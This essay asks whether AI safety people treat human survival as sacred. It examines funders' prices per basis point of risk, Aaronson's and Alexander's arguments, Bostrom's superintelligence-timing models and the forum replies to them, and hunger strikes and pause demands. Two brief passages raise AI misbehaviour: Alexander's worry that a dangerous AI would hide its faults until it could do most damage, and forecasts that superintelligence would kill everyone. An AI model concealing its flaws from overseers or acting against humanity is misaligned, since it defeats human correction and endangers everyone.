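NunoSempere tried to turn such prices into rules for SoGive, an organisation that evaluates charities. For the lowest threshold, NunoSempere assumes that the existential risk community spends everything it has, between $3 billion and $15 billion, and eliminates the entire risk, estimated at 7% to 30%. Spending $9 billion to remove 18 percentage points, for example, costs $5 million per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). NunoSempere's average is $5.4 million per basis point, and under the rule funders should be eager to support anything cheaper.

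The highest threshold is based on an imagined "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, pays each $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and reduces the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. The middle of these ranges gives a total of roughly $30 trillion, or $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points of risk removed. NunoSempere would reject any project that costs more per basis point. A donor who pays more is probably supporting a grossly inefficient project or has fallen for a "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to justify almost any expense.

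The comparison with technical AI safety research, such as paying talented PhD students to work on it, falls between the two. To price this research, NunoSempere guesses that everyone who has worked on AI safety has together removed 0.01% to 2% of existential risk, then divides the cost of their careers by that reduction. The median result is $27 million per basis point, with a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. SoGive's own staff questioned several of the inputs. NunoSempere also concedes that the community may have made things worse by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become and being involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

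Funders probably do not follow rules like these closely. No major funder appears to have published a price per basis point in 2025 or 2026. NunoSempere wrote the thresholds several years before posting them in July 2026, and now doubts that such work is worth the effort, given the idiosyncrasies of funding institutions. By NunoSempere's account, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports much AI safety research, spends about an hour on each grant, which leaves little time to estimate basis points. The prices are therefore better evidence of how some effective altruists think funders should reason than of what funders do.

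A figure for a whole country would be more revealing, because a government that spends more on safety has to take the money from schools, pensions or private consumption. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a forum post, uses Jones's model to argue that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more on AI safety. It estimates global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, and multiplying that sum gives between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion. Someone who held safety sacred might welcome the increase but would have no reason to accept the upper limit, which exists because Jones's model weighs safety against ordinary consumption. The post does not make clear whether its author would want to cut spending above the limit.

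### The habit of multiplying

Effective altruists and readers of LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's early essays, commonly put numbers on terrible things. Yudkowsky's *Circular Altruism* (2008) asks readers to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500. The gamble saves 450 lives on average, and he argues that people who want to help others, rather than feel good about themselves, should "shut up and multiply" and take it.

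In the essay, Yudkowsky also mentions the research on sacred values and treats such values as an obstacle to saving lives. He gives an anecdote in which a report to a government agency recommended a life-saving project as cost-effective. The agency rejected the report because it put a dollar value on human life, and then decided against the project.

People who admire this essay have learned to see outrage at a price as a mistake, so their calm on the forum is weak evidence about what they hold sacred. Like the libertarians in Tetlock's experiment, they might be annoyed only by someone who refused to discuss the price. The forum also attracts people who enjoy such questions. Anyone who found Zhang's question repellent could have ignored it, and the replies would not show their reaction.

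Research on the psychology of effective altruists offers little evidence of how strong the habit is. In 2024, researchers surveyed about 250 effective altruists and about 125 people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Both groups scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism. Both were also very willing to wait for a larger sum of money rather than take a smaller one now, which fits with an interest in the long-term future. But the researchers did not vary the number of lives at stake in any question, so the results don't show whether these people would be more willing than the public to pay extra to save 200,000 birds instead of 2,000.

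The surveys found that members thought their community was more uncompromising than it was. On average, effective altruists rated how promising it is to work on AI risk at 3.84 out of 5, but guessed that the community would rate it at 4.43. Alignment researchers expected their colleagues to see progress in AI capabilities as incompatible with progress in alignment, but most disagreed. An outsider who relies only on members' descriptions of the movement could make the same mistake and see a sacred value that few members hold.

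More than 60% of the alignment researchers surveyed supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. How much a person valued liberty was the most useful of the personality and moral scores in a statistical model predicting who supported this. If safety overrode everything else for these people, their views on liberty should have had little to do with their views on a pause. But people who value liberty may also expect governments to enforce a pause badly, so they could oppose one because they doubt it would make anyone safer.

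### Two per cent for the answers to everything

Scott Aaronson's answer is more informative than the forum members' because he considered accepting extinction risk in exchange for something other than safety. Aaronson is a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, and when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* (2023) he was spending a year at OpenAI looking for ways to make its products safer. In it, he defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. His examples include the true theory of quantum gravity and why there is anything at all. He confesses that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

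Aaronson's answer of 200 basis points, or 2%, amounts to 160 million expected deaths with today's population. Some economic models still allow a risk that large, since the planner in Jones's model accepts up to 2.6% for infinite consumption even when γ is 3. But Aaronson's answer is large compared with the amounts on the forum, and a person who held survival sacred would have had to say zero.

In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says the 2% was a risk he would accept, not a forecast, though many readers took it for one. He then forecasts a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity. On balance, he favours going ahead "with extreme caution".

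This second argument compares two chances of survival, so even someone who held survival sacred could accept it. The Faust parameter is the better test because it measures how much risk to survival someone would accept in exchange for knowledge, rather than for a better chance of survival.

But knowledge may be sacred to Aaronson. In the follow-up, he describes his whole life as a fight against people who fear and suppress intelligence, and says he can't easily side with them against an AI. If so, he faced a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one, and he might give a much lower number if the prize were a trillion dollars. He is also unusual in the AI safety community. He calls himself a moderate, and his first post defended the existence of systems that others in the movement wanted to shut down.

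One reader who worried about AI objected that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below about 30%, so Aaronson should oppose AI by his own standard. The reader did not object to weighing human survival against something else. Someone outraged by that comparison would not have needed a forecast to reject it.

### Never betting everything

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for years, replied to Aaronson's first post in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023). Aaronson had compared AI with nuclear power, which activists held back out of fear, doing lasting harm to the climate. Alexander agrees about nuclear power but thinks a technology that could kill everyone needs a different rule. He does not address the Faust parameter.

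Alexander takes the rule from gambling. Suppose a casino offers double or nothing on a coin flip, and a slightly psychic gambler guesses right 75% of the time. She gains 50% of her stake on average. If she starts with $1,000 and bets everything five times in a row, she ends up with about $7,600 on average, but has a 76% chance of ending up with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for choosing the size of a bet, she should stake half of her money each time. Alexander concludes that nobody should bet everything at once, even at excellent odds. He considers science and technology excellent bets, but thinks that building something that could destroy the world means staking the whole world.

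Anyone who followed the Kelly criterion strictly would treat survival like a sacred value. Under the criterion, a gambler maximises the average logarithm of her wealth, and the logarithm approaches minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. She therefore has to refuse any bet that could leave her with nothing, however unlikely the loss and however large the prize. Applied to humanity, the rule would count extinction as an infinite loss.

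Alexander writes that every technology carries some risk of destroying the world, and he accepts that risk when it is tiny. His example is the first vaccination, with a made-up risk of 0.000000001%, which for 8 billion people averages less than a tenth of a death. He also agrees with Aaronson that it would be depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI and humanity died of something else a century or two later. But he objects to treating AI like other technologies. If humanity tried ten things as dangerous as AI, each with an even chance of going well, its chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

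Alexander would take a one-in-100-billion risk for vaccines and would not repeatedly take a 50% risk for abundance, but he doesn't say what the largest risk he would accept is. His answer on vaccines also weighs lives against lives, so it doesn't show what risk he would take for money. Like some of the people who judged Baron and Leshner's engineered wheat, he may treat a one-in-100-billion risk as zero.

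Several readers thought that Alexander had misapplied the Kelly criterion. They pointed out that it suits people for whom money matters less as they get richer, and that someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last should bet everything. Others argued that AI research consists of many small bets, so under the criterion humanity should proceed step by step and slow down if something goes wrong. But this works only if early failures are small enough to learn from, and Alexander worries that a dangerous AI would hide its faults until it could do the most damage.

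*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, contains a similar refusal. It endorses staking all the money one plans to donate on a 51% chance of doubling it, except where losing would badly harm others. The economist Tyler Cowen had put a larger version of this bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with a 51% chance of gaining a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing the only one. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it. The post's author strongly disagrees with him, but admits to not knowing how to defend refusing the bet without the easy excuses.

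This is perhaps the closest any of these writers comes to a refusal that doesn't depend on calculation. The author accepts a bet with money but rejects one with the Earth at the same odds. Someone who places a finite value on the Earth could still make the same choices, because other donors can carry on if one loses everything, whereas nobody can replace a lost Earth. A person who turns down a 49% risk of extinction might also accept a risk of one in a million.

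All of these people chose to discuss the question in public. A survey could put it to everyone in a group, including those who would rather not think about it. The Institute for Security and Technology did something close to this with people who work in national security. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above their threshold for no longer supporting the push to keep the United States ahead in AI. The figure includes anyone whose threshold was zero, since any probability would meet or exceed it. To distinguish people who accept no risk from people who think the present risk is too high, a researcher would have to ask for the threshold itself. Nobody seems to have asked a representative group of AI safety people for theirs.

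## How AI safety people reacted when the trade was proposed openly

In February 2026, Nick Bostrom, a founder of the AI safety field, proposed a trade that a sacred value would forbid. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that people alive today may be better off if someone builds superintelligence fairly soon, even at a substantial risk that it kills everyone. He posted the paper on LessWrong as well as on his own website, and readers argued about it at length. Their replies are informal evidence of how people committed to AI safety react to such a proposal from one of their own.

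Bostrom offers longer life in exchange for the risk. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. This is a tragic trade-off because lives are at stake on both sides, and people usually tolerate such trade-offs better than trading lives for money. Anger at his proposal would therefore be stronger evidence of a sacred value than anger at a company that risks extinction for revenue. A calm refusal would be weak evidence, because anyone who gives weight to future generations, as Bostrom did in 2003, has a reason to refuse without holding anything sacred.

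### A break-even risk of 97%

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

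(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people would have had anyway. The break-even risk is therefore about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

This calculation treats every year of life as equally valuable. It leaves out everyone who would be born later and the possibility of waiting until superintelligence is safer.

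### How waiting changes the answer

In Bostrom's next model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting has a cost, because people keep dying of other causes at a rate of about 1 in 40 a year. Under these assumptions, life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. If safety work achieves nothing, k is zero and the formula gives 97% again. If it removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk is 19%. If it removes half each year, they should wait until the risk is 3.4%. Slower progress justifies launching at a higher risk, because each year of waiting reduces the risk less.

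The table shows the best delay if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds one assumption to those in the rows above it.

| Assumption | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
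| Life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the break-even risk. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. With no safety progress, discounting alone cuts the break-even risk from 97% to 44%. A better life after the launch makes people more impatient, and diminishing returns make them more cautious. With all these adjustments, people who start with a 50% risk still launch when it has fallen to about 21%.

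Bostrom then assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers can study a finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### What Bostrom did not claim

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. Replying to critics on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that this view is correct, but he thought it might be one part of a more plausible view and so worth examining separately.

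Readers could easily miss these limits. The abstract mentions the person-affecting view once, then says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". In the copy on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if someone developed superintelligence reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version has "becomes plausible". Critics who accused him of overstating his conclusion had some grounds.

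### Barnett's taboo

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, favours faster AI development and welcomed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the discussion of the paper, he predicted that LessWrong would receive it badly because it "violates a major taboo in the community". He meant that people there avoid giving serious weight to the harm a pause would do to billions of living people by delaying medical progress.

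He was right that most commenters would dislike the paper. But a taboo in Tetlock's sense makes it an offence even to consider a comparison, and the commenters considered this one in detail. One replied that Barnett had misunderstood what they care about. This commenter wrote that many people in the community live in dread of losing their own lives and their families, and that their worry isn't mainly about the far future.

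Another reader denied that delaying a cure harms anyone, and called the delay "a forgone benefit". Barnett answered that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation does harm the patient. A person can take both killing and preventing a rescue seriously, but favour a pause because they think killing is worse, so this disagreement doesn't require a sacred value on either side.

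Barnett used strong moral language too. He argued that future people are so numerous that giving them significant weight makes the interests of everyone alive today negligible. He called giving them that weight "a ghastly moral stance" and said he would reject it even if he thought the risks of faster development were higher. He was rejecting a moral theory, and he admits that his case for faster development depends largely on the risk being low, but a similar sentence from an opponent of AI might look like insensitivity to consequences.

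### Häggström's anger and his reasons

Häggström writes that he finds AI accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He accuses Bostrom of a "shockingly elitist mindset" and says the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares. Tetlock and his colleagues would count harsh judgments of character as part of outrage. Yet Häggström also says Bostrom is right to consider both pros and cons, so the comparison itself does not seem to offend him.

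Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't count future generations, whom Häggström cares about, or most of what living people want apart from long and pleasant lives. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects the person to ask, with an obscenity, what he has been smoking, rather than answer 95% or even 1%. If his guess is right, ordinary people are quicker than Häggström to refuse the calculation.

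He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would settle for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Some of his anger is about Bostrom's conduct. He calls the paper's statement that it covers only existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policy its numbers seem to support. He also blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one about future generations, perhaps until after a misaligned superintelligence has destroyed everything. Someone who believes a paper could help cause a catastrophe has reason to be furious with its author, whether or not they hold survival sacred.

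### The critic who reran the model

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* wrote that the paper had mainly become a list of justifications for a "small, probably malevolent group of people", meaning anyone who would kill 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the other 3%.

The argument began with a footnote in which Bostrom says his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years would then be as good as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Nearly everyone would find the massacre horrible, but the commenter thought anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble worse, because survivors of the massacre could have children.

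Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. He added that killing randomly chosen people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that the killing would also give people very unequal lives, which some would consider bad in itself. The commenter admitted having neglected inequality but still disagreed, saying that calculating the ideal launch date was "like modeling the 'best' time to enact horror".

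This is the closest anyone in the discussion came to refusing to calculate. But the same person had already programmed Bostrom's model and found a mistake in one of his tables, where a delay of 14.3 years should have been about 31.4. They had also calculated how long people would wait before launch if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the wait would be 11 years instead of 8 months. Life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. If people gave up half of their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every scenario.

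The commenter used 10% as an illustration, so it doesn't show how much they would personally give up. But despite their outrage, they compared extinction with longer life twice, and someone who thought it wrong even to make that comparison would hardly have done so.

### Counting the comments

The table sorts 24 top-level comments on the LessWrong post and leaves out all replies, including Bostrom's. Some comments fit more than one row, and one, which compares Bostrom's plan to skidding a car along the edge of a cliff, doesn't fit any.

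| What the comment does | Number of comments |
|---|---|
| Condemns Bostrom or people who would accept the trade | 3 |
| Refuses to compare extinction with longer lives | 0 |
| Disputes the numbers, the scenarios or the lack of alternatives | 13 |
| Appeals to future people or humanity's survival | 10 |
| Appeals to consent or to what people actually want | 3 |
| Supports the paper | 2 |

One of the three condemnations reads "What the hell, Nick? I thought you were an honest person." The commenter says only a monstrous person would take this risk when the odds of failure are high, because failure would prevent all later generations from living. The comment therefore also counts as an appeal to future people, but not as a refusal to compare, since its judgment depends on the odds. The commenter also says the paper's content is fine and the framing is the problem.

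Another commenter considered the trade, although their objection to getting so many numbers out of a contrived theory sounds like a refusal. They looked up their own estimates in one of Bostrom's tables, found the answer roughly right, and suggested improving human intelligence instead of rushing to build AI, which makes this a dispute over alternatives. They also appealed to humanity's survival, complaining that Bostrom ignores the difference between dying and leaving no recognisable posterity.

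In a simpler case, a commenter asked how likely medicine is to greatly extend life within 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. Bostrom shows that such progress would justify a longer wait, but he never estimates its probability. The comment counts only as a dispute over the inputs to his analysis.

If most of these people held survival sacred, one would expect many of them to condemn or refuse the trade and to show little interest in the details of the model. If they saw survival as a large but finite stake, one would expect them to argue about the model's inputs and appeal to future people, who make up most of the stake if they are counted. People who cared mainly about consent would ask who gets to decide.

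The counts are most consistent with commenters weighing a large but finite stake. Only one of the 24 comments clearly raises the question of who decides. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that in Bostrom's version of the surgery a social planner, not the patient, chooses whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that one can analyse the trade-offs to help a patient who still makes the final decision.

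In seven of the 13 disputes over inputs, commenters deny, at least in part, that people have to choose between superintelligence and death. They point to ordinary medical research, less powerful AI, or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Denying that a trade-off is necessary can be a sign of a sacred value, but these are also reasonable objections within Bostrom's own model, where lower death rates make waiting less harmful. The commenter who asked for the probability of a medical breakthrough, for example, wanted a better calculation.

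Some of the other comments don't fit well with the idea that survival is sacred. Two commenters objected that Bostrom had ignored outcomes worse than extinction, and one gave the example of powerful people using AI to keep everyone else in servitude forever. Someone who held survival sacred probably wouldn't rank a future with living humans below one with none. Another commenter wanted Bostrom to give more weight to humanity's survival, but for the sake of art and science, and would trade many people like Willy Loman, the failed salesman in Arthur Miller's play, for one mathematician like Leonhard Euler.

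The zero in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone too disgusted to discuss the paper could have closed the page. LessWrong also rewards arguments more than expressions of disgust. Nobody posted a matching paper about a different danger, so it isn't clear how much of the criticism was about extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) brought Bostrom's abstract to the readers of an economics blog. They might make a useful comparison group, but no one seems to have compared their reactions with those on LessWrong.

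### What the anger was about

The table leaves out replies, which included some of the harshest remarks. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared Bostrom's person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care how many others they kill to avoid it, an outlook he called "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

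By his own account, though, Habryka was angry about a weak argument that could lead people into a grave mistake, not about the policy the paper favoured. He agreed that people shouldn't lightly dismiss high-risk strategies, and guessed that he cares less about future people than about those alive today. He said he would have objected in the same way to a paper that opposed AI because of job losses without asking whether losing jobs is bad.

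Bostrom reasonably replied that his earlier papers on existential risk also followed a single moral view to its conclusions, and he thought that view was even further from how governments make decisions. He asked whether those papers deserved the same treatment. Habryka answered that he liked them because their starting point seemed closer to the truth and, as he remembered it, they defended their moral assumptions. His position is consistent, but he may have been more forgiving of papers whose conclusions he shared.

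Bostrom's reputation makes the anger harder to interpret. Häggström describes the paper as a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, and the commenter who had thought him honest sounds betrayed. An unknown economist might have provoked less anger with the same numbers. But one critic wrote that he would normally be wary of disagreeing with Bostrom, so respect may also have softened some responses.

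At least one reader expressed a wish to punish, which is another part of outrage. The reader took up the image of a car skidding along a cliff and wrote that anyone who did that with the reader's family on board would regret it. People say similar things about dangerous drivers, and it doesn't mean they would refuse to accept any risk when driving their family.

### An earlier proposal to gamble

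Bostrom was not the first person in the community to suggest accepting some extinction risk from AI. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent "could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity". Binder weighed the danger of launching superintelligence against other existential risks that build up while humanity waits. Both options in that trade put survival at risk, so even someone who held survival sacred could accept the gamble.

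Binder thanked Owen Cotton-Barratt and Fin Moorhouse for their encouragement and feedback. Both also commented on Bostrom's paper, as did Toby Ord. Giving feedback doesn't imply agreement, but evidently none of them thought it improper to ask how much extinction risk is worth taking. Binder was more worried about who would answer the question, warning that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks than would be rational for humanity.

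## What protest, public demands and career choices can show

A few people in the AI safety community have gone without food for weeks or accepted arrest, which is a much greater sacrifice than spending an evening arguing with Bostrom on a forum. Their conduct is harder to fake than a comment, but it is only a proxy for the markers of a sacred value, because nobody set it up as a test or offered them anything in exchange for a higher risk of extinction.

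### Hunger strikes

In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, who helped found Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. In a statement reproduced in the LessWrong post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned about AI risk*, he called on the company's managers and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately, repair the harm already done, and do everything they could to end the race to build more powerful AI. He would have ended the fast for less, telling Futurism that if Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would not stop, Amodei owed him an explanation "to my face". Anthropic did not respond. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Reichstadter gave up after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, denouncing a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race".

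Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began fasting outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet joined him on the third day. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to state publicly that the company would halt work on its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies did the same. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he had looked for a request that would improve the world and that Hassabis might agree to within weeks. DeepMind did not respond.

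Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a third fast in November 2026, again outside Anthropic. He wants the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, dates his first daily update to 23 November, and he was still fasting on 2 December. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end his protest. Four depend on companies or governments:

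- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic stops developing AI and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.

He would also stop if his health fell below limits he had set, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if he found a better use for his time, such as looking for ways to improve human cognition.

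A protester who lists "a better use for my time" among his conditions for stopping is comparing his sacrifice with the alternatives. But those conditions don't show what risk he would accept. If Anthropic prints the warning label, he plans to take the same demand to OpenAI, so he evidently doesn't think the label makes up for the danger. Reichstadter's request for an explanation is limited evidence in the same way, because he could have gone home after a conversation with Amodei and still refused every trade involving human survival.

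### Why sacrifice does not show refusal to trade

A hunger striker gives up an ordinary good, his comfort or health, for AI safety. That alone doesn't show that he holds safety sacred, because people who pay a great deal for something may still sell it at a higher price, as homeowners often do. To find out, someone would have to offer him ordinary goods in exchange for giving up some safety.

A person can also have reason to go on hunger strike if they place only a finite value on preventing human extinction. Suppose a man believes that his hunger strike will lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that would save eight lives on average, so he could decide to risk his own life by comparing the number of lives at stake. He might be badly wrong about the one in a billion, but that would be a mistake about the effect of hunger strikes and wouldn't show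 that he holds a sacred value.

Hunger strikers also want attention. In *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, another faster answers "Yes" to the question of whether they are seeking attention, and explains that more followers would help both them and the cause. A sceptic who commented on a copy of the post about Reichstadter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that his fast could not force Anthropic to do anything and would mostly reach people who already agreed with him. The sceptic suggested, "cynically", that it might serve to show loyalty to other radicals in the movement. This is a guess about a stranger's motives, but a reasonable one to consider, because identity fusion can also lead people to make sacrifices. Reichstadter had also fasted for two weeks over climate change, so his willingness to go hungry may owe as much to his temperament as to anything specific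 to AI.

His closing words do express outrage, but at what the companies were doing, not at anyone for considering a trade.

### Blockades and a defence based on weighing harms

In its first blockades, Stop AI blocked the road outside one OpenAI building on 12 September 2024 and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October, according to the group's events page for a planned trial. On 22 February 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. The police offered to let them continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. Reichstadter later went to jail for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI, as KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF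 protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports.

A jury convicted one of the February protesters, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, on four misdemeanour charges. In mid-2026 she was sentenced to two weeks in jail and expected to serve one. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* adds that the judge dismissed one of the charges on free-speech grounds. Kaufmyn was undeterred, but she said the group was shifting its focus from AI executives to City Hall because legislators "need to stop those companies".

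By asking the protesters to move a few feet to the sidewalk, the police were in effect asking them to end the blockade, because people on the sidewalk no longer block a door. Their refusal therefore doesn't show that they would reject even a tiny compromise. The shift to City Hall suggests that Kaufmyn, at least, chooses her methods by what she expects them to achieve.

The group's members planned to plead necessity, a defence under which someone may break a law to prevent a greater harm. They would argue that blocking OpenAI's entrance was justified because the company "is building something that could kill everyone". This defence depends on comparing two harms and choosing the smaller one, which is how a person with a large but finite stake reasons. But it's weak evidence of what the defendants believe, because people on trial use whatever defence the law allows.

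Other groups have used similar tactics. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested demonstrators at its headquarters (Pho 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

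### What would lift the ban

A public demand can be more informative than an arrest because campaigners sometimes include the conditions under which they would relent. Demanding a halt that no evidence could lift would be a sign of insensitivity to consequences.

The best-known demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably and strong public support for building it. The table compares this statement with other demands.

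| Campaigner | Demand | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race | Each company commits to pausing frontier AI development | Applies only if the other major companies pause too |
| Irreplaceable | A pause in AI development | Until the public and Congress have set rules |
| Pause AI | No training of the most powerful systems | Until developers can show that the systems are safe |
| Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition on superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
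| Yudkowsky and Soares | No superintelligence for the foreseeable future | Until people understand AI far better |
| Stop AI | A permanent global ban on superintelligence | None |

Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, brought dozens of people to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March 2026 (Campbell, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, 2026). Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, held rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses on 20 October, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

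Someone who treats a rule against building superintelligence as sacred should not sign a statement that describes when building it would be acceptable. They might sign anyway if they expected scientists never to agree that it was safe, but most of these demands are still evidence that the people making them don't hold such a rule sacred. Those people may still treat survival as sacred, because none of the conditions allows superintelligence in return for benefits such as wealth or medical cures. A campaigner who would allow it once it is safe has not agreed to accept any risk of extinction for those benefits.

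The Statement's two conditions also address different worries. Scientific consensus would satisfy someone who fears the deaths, while public support matters most to someone who thinks that nobody may impose such a risk without consent. A signatory might care about only one of these, and readers can't tell which from the signature.

### The position of Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe themselves as "ardent fans of most technology". They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and they reject the precautionary principle, which roughly means holding back a new technology until someone shows it is harmless. They oppose superintelligence now because they believe it would, "with high probability", kill everyone, and because humanity would get no second chance.

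An argument that depends on a high probability of catastrophe could lead to a different conclusion if the probability were low. They stress that they are not warning about a fringe risk "just to be on the safe side", which suggests they distinguish a likely catastrophe from a remote one. But they don't say what they would do if they put the risk at 1% or at one in a million. A person who expects almost certain death and a person who holds survival sacred would give the same advice about building superintelligence today.

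They also deny that people must choose between protecting those alive today and securing a good long-term future that includes other kinds of minds. They think waiting to build superintelligence is best for both, because one built in a hurry would probably fill the galaxies with nothing of value. Denying the trade-off can be a sign of a sacred value, but it could equally be a correct conclusion from their beliefs about AI. To find out which, one would have to ask them about a superintelligence that would kill everyone but then create a flourishing alien civilisation. They come close to answering when they call killing everyone who stands in the way of such a vision "supervillain behavior". That sounds like a moral limit as well as a forecast, though the limit could be a rule against murder rather than a refusal to accept any risk.

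They also think the value of survival depends on what kind of future follows. They call a civilisation locked forever into the values of 21st-century humans "outright dystopian", but do not say how much extinction risk they would accept to avoid one.

### The demand for a permanent ban

Stop AI is the only group in the table with no stated condition, so its demand fits a sacred rule best. In November 2025, its interim leader told KALW (2025), a San Francisco radio station, that the group wants a "permanent global ban" on artificial superintelligence. Gazetteer SF describes a broader aim, a permanent ban on all AI development. The difference matters because someone could want superintelligence banned forever and still welcome other AI, such as a system that reads X-rays.

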